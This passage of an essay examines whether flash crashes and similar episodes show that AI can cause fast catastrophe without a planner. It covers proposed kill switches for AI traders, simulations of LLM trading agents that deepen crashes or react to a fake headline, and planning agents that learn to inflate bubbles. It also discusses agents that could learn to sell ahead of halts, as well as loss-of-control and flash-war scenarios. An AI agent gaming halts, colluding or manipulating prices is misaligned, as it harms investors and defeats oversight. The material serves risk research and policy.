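The most effective of these controls applied at a point that every order had to pass through. All E-mini trading goes through CME's computers, so CME could stop it instantly. US shares trade on many exchanges, and in 2010 the New York Stock Exchange could slow its own trading while the others carried on. Price bands fixed this because every exchange has to obey the same band. Wikipedia's administrators can similarly stop a bot because it can change pages only through an account that they can block.

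The quickest controls also relied on a limit that someone had set in advance. Citigroup's blocks rejected $248 billion of shares before anyone knew there was a mistake, while its warnings worked only if the trader acted on them, and he thought his order was fine. Knight's staff saw the trouble within minutes but spent most of an hour deciding what to do. Good limits are hard to choose, though, because traders can prepare for a limit they know about, and if reaching it closes the market for the day, as it did in China, they may rush to sell before that happens.

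Damage was also easier to undo when there was a record of the earlier state. Wikipedia keeps every old version of a page, so an editor can restore one with a few clicks. An exchange's list of trades lets it cancel a sale and return the shares. The shops that sold goods for a penny in 2014 had records too, but these couldn't bring back parcels that had already left the warehouse.

### Stopping AI traders

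Regulators are now asking whether such controls would work on AI systems that choose their own trades. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time. According to Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, he said the risks to watch included herding, in which many traders make the same move at once, and closer links between areas such as government bond trading.

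The committee later accused the Bank of waiting to see what would happen. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in a letter of 1 April 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was using scenarios and simulations to study herding.

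That June, in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at a European Central Bank conference, Breeden asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that could restrict or halt everyone's trading if faulty AI models set off a crash. She was concerned that AI agents might respond in the same way to the same triggers and make a stressed market more volatile, especially if their aims had drifted from their original ones. She thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything the agents do.

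She raised this as a question, and also asked whether markets are resilient enough and whether agents' aims could include public policy goals. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the BIS on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* called the speech a potential shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough. In September, Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was also calling for a kill switch.

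For now, AI agents seem to do little of the trading themselves. Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, published in October, 80% of the 105 firms that responded in full had deployed agents. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that these firms used agents mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, and cautions that the results describe only the firms that took part.

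In his Bank of England speech *Principals and Agents* on 11 November 2026, Hall returned to the subject and warned that AI trading agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Later that month the Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across firms (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

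Hall's point about liquidity is a problem for a switch that turns off only the AI traders. If those traders supply many of the offers to buy, cutting them off in a falling market removes buyers, as the market makers' withdrawal did in 2010. A halt for everyone avoids this, and regulators don't have to work out which orders came from an AI system. But it brings back the problem China had. AI agents that can learn would probably learn where the halts are, and might sell ahead of them faster than people could. An agent that had bet on a fall might even gain by pushing the price into a halt. The Bank could use its simulations to test whether agents would behave this way.

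Halts also need a single point of control, which many markets lack. British government bonds trade largely through dealers, and the pound has no central exchange. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, suggests using payment networks instead. If AI agents depend on systems such as Visa and SWIFT, withdrawing their access could work as a kill switch, even if enforcement were imperfect. This would stop an agent from spending but wouldn't undo its existing trades. If the agent had borrowed to trade and could no longer pay its lender, the lender might sell its holdings just when regulators wanted less selling.

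Bank runs may be the hardest case. The US central banker Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that AI agents acting for ordinary customers could speed up bank runs and overwhelm the usual safeguards, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. A bank could stop withdrawals at a set threshold, but an agent that knew the threshold would have good reason to withdraw its customer's money just before the bank reached it.

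## Whether the episodes show that a fast AI catastrophe needs no planner

In each episode something eventually limited the damage, such as an automatic pause, a reset price or a person who could switch a program off. Writers who see the Flash Crash as a warning about AI expect less protection elsewhere. Their argument needs four claims:

- Programs can cause harm that none of them aims at.
- The harm can grow faster than people can respond.
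- Programs interact in the same way, or soon will, in fields where nobody could undo the damage.
- Nothing would stop the damage there in time.

If all four are true, a fast AI catastrophe doesn't need a planner, meaning a goal-directed agent that causes the catastrophe to serve its aim. The episodes are direct evidence about unintended harm and speed, but only indirect evidence about fields where nobody can undo the damage.

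### Unintended harm and speed

Knight's loss is enough to show that programs can do harm that nobody intended. The evidence that programs can do great harm by reacting to each other is weaker. Among the four episodes, only the Flash Crash is evidence of this, and economists still dispute its causes, which may include Navinder Sarao's deception. The crypto crash of 2025 is some further evidence, but it began with real news.

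Speed matters most when the harm feeds on itself. Harm that doubles every ten seconds could in theory grow about a billionfold in the five minutes that people might need to stop it. In practice it would run out of buyers or money first, but it would still do all the damage it could before anyone acted, even if people halved their response time.

Knight's loss grew more slowly than that, and a rule to shut off the program first and investigate afterwards would have prevented most of it. So whether people can stop the harm in time depends partly on what they have prepared.

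### One crash, two kinds of warning

Grey and Segerie use the Flash Crash as a small example of a "decisive" failure, which has a clear trigger but comes from a weakness that builds up beforehand. They think worse versions could strike several fields at once.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares six kinds of catastrophic AI risk and gives each a historical parallel. For sudden loss of control, in which a single very capable AI carries out a harmful plan, the parallel is the 1973 military coup in Chile. Gradual loss of control involves many systems and no single culprit. Chin's parallel for it is the Flash Crash, because the market collapsed in minutes but had taken years to become dependent on automated trading.

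So the two accounts disagree less than their labels suggest, because Grey and Segerie describe the collapse while Chin describes the years that made it possible. The label still affects the remedy. Chin thinks developers would have to prevent a sudden loss of control mostly by halting work on dangerous systems in time. Halting work is much harder with gradual loss, because people want the capabilities that lead to it, so prevention mostly means managing how AI spreads through society.

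The 2010 Flash Crash doesn't fit well as a precedent for gradual loss of control. In Chin's main scenario, AI displaces workers until people can't afford basic needs, without any crash. During the Flash Crash, people kept control of the market, and trading was close to normal within half an hour. Chin acknowledges that nobody lost their life or their autonomy.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts its case studies by kind of failure. It lists the Flash Crash under network effects and destabilising dynamics, but not under conflict, collusion or emergent agency (where a group of systems comes to behave like an agent with its own aims). This fits the evidence well, since the main accounts of the crash describe many programs responding to the same prices, and none describes them acting together towards a goal.

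*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) also says only that hard-to-predict interactions between trading algorithms "contributed to" a brief loss of roughly a trillion dollars. The review put none of the companies' papers in its category for the safety of interacting AI systems, but it noted that this understated their work on the subject.

The trillion-dollar figure, which Grey and Segerie, and Chin, also use, can mislead. It measures the fall in the total market value of shares, and almost all of that value came back within half an hour. The lasting losses came from trades at bad prices that the exchanges did not cancel, and on each of those trades one side's loss was the other side's gain.

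### Who ended the crash

Grey and Segerie write that human intervention restored stability. For the E-mini, the evidence suggests that the exchange's automatic pause did so, though people had designed it beforehand. Grey and Segerie's description fits individual shares better, because staff at trading firms had to decide whether to restart their systems.

If people saved the market by reacting in time, they might be unable to stop a faster crash, which makes a catastrophe elsewhere more likely. If an automatic pause was the main reason the market recovered, then programs that act too fast for people to intervene can be stopped automatically. The risk in other fields then depends on whether anyone has installed a similar safeguard and whether it would work there.

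In Danielsson's (2024) game-theoretic model of financial crises, AI makes crises faster and more severe by worsening existing weaknesses, such as heavy borrowing. But the likelihood of a crisis also depends directly on how well the authorities engage with AI. Danielsson proposes that authorities build their own AI systems, connect them to those of private firms and set up emergency support that starts automatically. On this view, stopping a cascade depends heavily on preparation.

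### Flash wars

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, applies the example of the Flash Crash to war in *Army of None* (2018). He describes a "flash war", in which two countries' automated weapons respond to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before commanders understand what is happening. It might begin when one side's system mistakes a patrol for an attack and fires. The other side's system fires back, which seems to confirm the attack.

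The loop gain depends on how strongly each side responds. If each side answers every strike with 1.2 strikes on average, each full round multiplies the number of strikes by 1.44, and ten rounds turn one strike into about 38. If each side answers with 0.8 strikes instead, the exchange dies out, and the tenth round is about a hundredth the size of the first strike. Planners on each side can choose only their own response, and they may not know the enemy's until fighting starts.

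Scharre points out that war has no referee who can halt it the way an exchange can halt trading. War also has no equivalent of the bargain hunters who help to reverse a fall in prices, and no one can cancel a missile strike afterwards as exchanges cancel trades.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch discusses similar cases in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* ("multipolar" means that no single AI system is in charge). In one story, two countries each set up a system that automatically launches an all-out attack if it detects one from the enemy, and a malfunction starts a war. In another version, people read the system's output and make the decision, but they have orders to retaliate, so the result is the same. Critch's point is that replacing the program with a person doesn't help if the person must follow the same rule. That would also apply to a trader under orders to sell whenever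 a price falls by 5%.

Most of the post is about slower failures. In Critch's "production web", companies hand over more and more of their work and management to AI, and trade mainly with each other. A company that slows down loses business to one that doesn't, and the web eventually uses up resources people need to live. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it continues whichever company or AI system carries out each part. Grey and Segerie cite the post for the idea that systems working exactly as designed can still do harm together.

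These scenarios describe cascades with permanent damage, but they don't show that the conditions for one exist. No flash war is on record. The production web would develop slowly enough that people would have years to notice it. A flash war would be fast, but governments would first have to arm programs and let them fire without approval. The weapons would be aiming at their targets, so some of the harm would be deliberate even if no one wanted the war. This may be why Grey and Segerie discuss flash wars with the misuse of AI, even though they count such wars as decisive failures.

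### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow's theory, which fits Knight's accident, also offers one way to judge which fields are at risk. Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set out the theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He sorted systems by two features, tight coupling and complex interactions. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't easily see.

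A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, because a muddle in one department rarely disrupts the others on the same day. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand how its parts affect each other. A nuclear plant has both complex interactions and tight coupling. Perrow thought small failures in such a plant would sooner or later combine into a serious accident, even if each safety device was sensible. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent.

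Perrow also thought that complex interactions and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management, which an organisation would find difficult to combine. Operators dealing with complex interactions need freedom to use their own judgement, because nobody can write instructions for unforeseen problems. Tight coupling calls for strict, rehearsed procedures, because there is no time to think.

The theory fits the four episodes quite well. Amazon's two repricers were loosely coupled and easy to understand. Wikipedia's bots interacted in ways their owners didn't foresee, but slowly. The two trading episodes were both complex and tightly coupled, and they did far more damage. Four cases are too few to confirm the theory, though, and it is easier to call a system complex or tightly coupled after it has failed.

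Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied apparent exceptions, which they called high-reliability organisations. US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres run complex, tightly coupled operations with very few serious accidents. Their staff train constantly, check each other's work and treat small errors as warnings. Authority is normally central, but in an emergency it passes to whoever knows most about the problem. Even a junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck can stop a landing that looks unsafe. This answers Perrow's point about management, because the organisation can switch between strict procedures and individual judgement.

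The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a series of near misses and concluded that Perrow's view explained them better, although the United States had never had an accidental nuclear war. Good management might explain that record, but luck could also have contributed.

Knight's case supports the high-reliability researchers, because an organisation that treated small errors as warnings might well have acted on the early e-mails and avoided the loss.

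Their approach is less helpful for the Flash Crash. A flight deck crew has at least a few seconds to wave off an aircraft, and its members belong to one organisation and share the same training. In 2010 the programs belonged to many competing firms, and no one could see what all of them were doing. Even the programs' automatic pauses made the crash worse by removing buyers. Perrow had warned that extra safety devices can make a system more complicated and create new ways for it to fail.

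### Limited losses

Sceptics can object that the harm was limited in all four episodes and that people undid some of it. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of the Flash Crash, share prices recovered by themselves, and Wikipedia editors could restore any page. Sceptics can argue that if these are the best available precedents for catastrophe, they suggest catastrophe is unlikely.

Much of the protection against lasting damage in these episodes came from their setting. Cancelled trades can restore money and bargain hunters can restore prices, but nothing similar can bring back people killed in a war.

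Grey and Segerie add that people can't learn from a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently cripples it, because nobody gets a second try. Researchers can also only study precedents that left someone able to study them, so the lack of total disasters in the past is little evidence about the chance of one.

That argument doesn't explain the lack of medium-sized disasters, because researchers would survive to study a cascade that killed ten thousand people. If interactions between programs often became disastrous, there should be some events worse than a stock market crash that reversed itself but less severe than the end of civilisation. The lack of any such event among these episodes is modest evidence that severe cascades are rare in today's systems. It is much weaker evidence about fields where programs don't yet act without approval.

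### Faults that do not fight back

Another objection is that a cascade doesn't adapt when people intervene, whereas a goal-directed agent may. But a fault can get worse without adapting, as it did at Knight when technicians removed the new code and so spread the fault to more servers. Their fix had the same effect as if the program had resisted them. A cascade can also get around an obstacle by accident, as some people thought orders did in 2010 when the New York Stock Exchange slowed its own trading.

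But a fault that doesn't adapt stays fixed once someone finds the right remedy. Suppose each attempt to stop a harmful program has a 50% chance of working. After five attempts, the program has a one in 32 chance, or about 3%, of still running. Now suppose the program learns from each attempt, so that after the first, each is half as likely to work as the one before. The chance that it is still running after five attempts is then about 30%, and even with unlimited attempts it never falls below about 29%.

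Without a planner, a catastrophe happens only if the harm becomes permanent before anyone finds a remedy that works, so the argument depends heavily on speed. A planner could move slowly and try again if its first attempt failed. Experience with trading halts and cancelled orders therefore helps people prepare for a catastrophe without a planner, but may be of little use against a planner.

Critch's production web falls between them. If one company switches off its AI systems, competitors take over its business, so the process recovers as if it had adapted. But the recovery is only as fast as competition between companies, so people have more time to respond than in a flash crash.

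### Trading agents that read the news

The programs in the four episodes mostly followed fixed rules. Researchers have now simulated markets of many traders that read news, learn from experience or plan ahead.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, which found missing safeguards in published trading systems, also reports an experiment with three large language models. The researchers gave each model 300 shares and showed it 108 market situations, three times each. In half of them, an unsourced headline said the company was under investigation over its accounts. The DeepSeek and Gemini models sold every time they saw the headline, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares.

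Without a headline, Luna never traded, DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if its holding had already lost money, and Gemini sometimes bought and sometimes sold.

The researchers then put agents with these habits into a simulated market for one stock worth $100 a share. Each agent managed one investor's 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. Other simulated traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price was below $100, so the price falls until they are buying roughly as fast as everyone else is selling. A program that sells 220,000 shares in five minutes sells about 733 a second, which would lower the price by about $9.17 (733 ÷ 80). In the simulation, such a program caused a fall of 9.2%, about as large as the Flash Crash.

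Adding 400 DeepSeek agents increased the fall to 17.3%. As the price dropped, their holdings lost money and they started selling too. If they all sold during the same four minutes, while the first program was still selling, they would add 500 shares a second. The same calculation would then give a fall of about $15.42. The simulated fall was probably deeper because the agents' orders arrived in bursts, and because the simulation made prices react more strongly to each sale as volatility rose.

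| What the researchers added to the 9.2% crash | Average deepest fall |
|---|---|
| 400 Luna agents | 9.2% |
| 400 Gemini agents | 10.8% |
| 400 agents, using a mix of the three models | 12.8% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents | 17.3% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents deciding every minute | 35.9% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents, with US price bands | 12.9% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents that stop trading after a 3% loss | 9.2% |

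No agent in this market was trying to cause a crash. Each was protecting a single investor, much as a nervous person might. The simulation therefore supports the claim that more capable programs can still cause harm that none of them intends. The result depends on the model, though, since agents that ignored price changes added nothing to the fall. The simulation also shows that faster decisions can make a cascade worse, because the agents that decided every minute sold sooner as prices fell.

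The fake headline also caused crashes. On its own it lowered the price by 0.1%, but the price fell at least 5% in 92% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in every run with 300. The price bands that US exchanges use didn't pause trading in any of the headline tests, because the agents' orders were spread over four minutes and the bands moved down with the price. Someone who had bet on a fall before posting the headline would have made money, and would count as a planner, though the agents would have done nearly all the damage.

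In 2013 hackers used a news agency's Twitter account to falsely report that an attack had injured Barack Obama. When given the original message, Gemini sold in 28% of cases, and its replies often identified the message as a known hoax. When the researchers changed the name to "the President", it sold in 96% of cases. Gemini seems to have sold less often in the first case because it recognized the old hoax, not because it judged the claim implausible.

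Controls outside the models worked much better. A limit that stopped an agent from trading after a 3% loss removed its contribution to the crash. An ordinary stop-loss, which sells at the same point, instead made the price fall by more than half in 400 of 450 tests, because each group of sales pushed other agents past their limits.

The simulation can't show whether such damage would last. It fixes the share's value at $100 and includes traders who always buy below that price, so the price was bound to recover. The outcome also depends on timing. When agents made decisions at their own intervals of one to ten minutes, the fake headline crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, but in 97% with 600.

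### Agents that learn to panic

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, studied a run on an investment fund, where the damage doesn't reverse itself. In their game, 50 investors each own one share of a fund, and 30 of them must choose whether to take their money out early. Anyone who leaves gets 1. To pay them, the fund has to sell assets in a hurry, which costs it 1.25 for each 1 it pays. If *W* investors leave, each one who stays earns

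(50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*) × 2*θ*,

where *θ* measures the strength of the economy and runs from 0 to 1.

If *θ* is 0.8, an investor who stays earns 1.60 if nobody else leaves and about 1.05 if the other 29 all leave, so staying is better either way. If *θ* is 0.6, the figures are 1.20 and 0.79, so the best choice is to do whatever the others do. A run can therefore start even on a sound bank.

The researchers used two kinds of AI investor. One kind, Q-learning agents, repeatedly tries both staying in the fund and taking its money out, and keeps an estimate of what each choice earns. These agents behaved sensibly when the payoff was certain. The researchers then introduced a probability of 1 − *θ* that the fund would pay nothing to investors who stayed, and raised the payoff in the other cases to keep the average unchanged. All the agents took their money out, even when the economy was strong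 and they would have earned more by staying.

The researchers call the cause the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove won't sit on a cold one either. *Ex Machina*, Anand and colleagues' full study, uses a learning rule in which each new result counts for a tenth of the estimate. Suppose that *θ* is 0.8 and the other investors are leaving, so an agent's estimate for staying is about 1.05. One failure to pay lowers it to about 0.94, less than the certain 1 from leaving. The agent then leaves and seldom tries staying again, so it has little chance to find out that its estimate is too low.

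The other investors were copies of a DeepSeek language model that reasoned through the problem from a written description. They never took their money out when the economy was strong. When the economy was in the middle range, where the best choice depends on what others do, copies with identical instructions formed different beliefs and made different choices. They agreed more when each copy received slightly different information about the economy, because this gave them a reason to expect one outcome over the other.

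If all 30 active investors leave, the fund spends 37.5 to pay them and has 12.5 left for the other 20 investors, whose shares were initially worth 20. Nothing in the game gives them back the 7.5 that the fund lost by selling in a hurry. This partly answers the objection that markets correct themselves, since a price can recover after a run, but a fund that sold its assets cheaply can't buy them back at the same price.

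The Q-learning agents are good evidence that a harmful outcome needs no planner, because they coordinated on a result that was bad for all of them. But they learned over 500,000 rounds of the same game, and each investor in a real run would have very few chances to learn. The experiment shows what repeated training can produce, which a bank or fund could test for before letting customers use its agents. Anand and colleagues suggest circuit breakers as one safeguard.

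### Speculators that plan

The agents in the simulations so far react. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes work with Winston Dou and Yan Ji on agents that can also predict how their trades will later change the market. In their simulations, a few speculators get information about an asset's value before other traders do. Positive-feedback traders, also called momentum traders, buy when the price rises and sell when it falls.

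Speculators that only reacted to past results learned to trade less aggressively, and so kept more of the profit from their information. When prices were steady, they learned to hold back because heavy trading by any one of them moved the price past a threshold, and the others then punished it by trading heavily too. When prices were very noisy, they gave up on heavy trading after a few bad results, much as the investors in the fund game gave up on staying. Goldstein and his co-authors call the first behavior artificial intelligence and the second "artificial stupidity". Both made the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

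The speculators that planned did something more damaging. To illustrate the pattern Goldstein describes with invented numbers, suppose good news raises an asset's value from $100 to $110. The speculators buy together and push the price to $120, while momentum traders follow them in. The speculators then sell to the momentum traders, and the price returns to $110. The speculators never communicated, and nobody had told them to manipulate the price.

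Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, explains why it is difficult for speculators to sustain a bubble together. When the price is far too high, each is tempted to sell before the others do. But if the bubble never becomes large, the others have little to threaten a defector with. The planning agents found trading rules that overcame both problems, using the price to tell whether the others were keeping to the pattern.

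Goldstein argues that such experiments carry over to real markets unusually well, because human volunteers may act differently when they know they are in an experiment, and algorithms have no such awareness. That removes one worry, but a program trained against other rivals, or in a market with different rules, might learn different behavior. The simulated market also had only a few well-informed speculators.

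These results don't contradict the claim that a fast catastrophe could happen without a planner, since the claim is only that planning isn't necessary. But they do show that planning can make markets more dangerous in a way that reacting does not. Like Sarao, the speculators aimed at profit, and they created bubbles to get it. They settled on this strategy when momentum trading was strong, and it depended on simpler traders. Without people or programs that buy because the price is rising, the speculators would have had nobody to sell to at the top.
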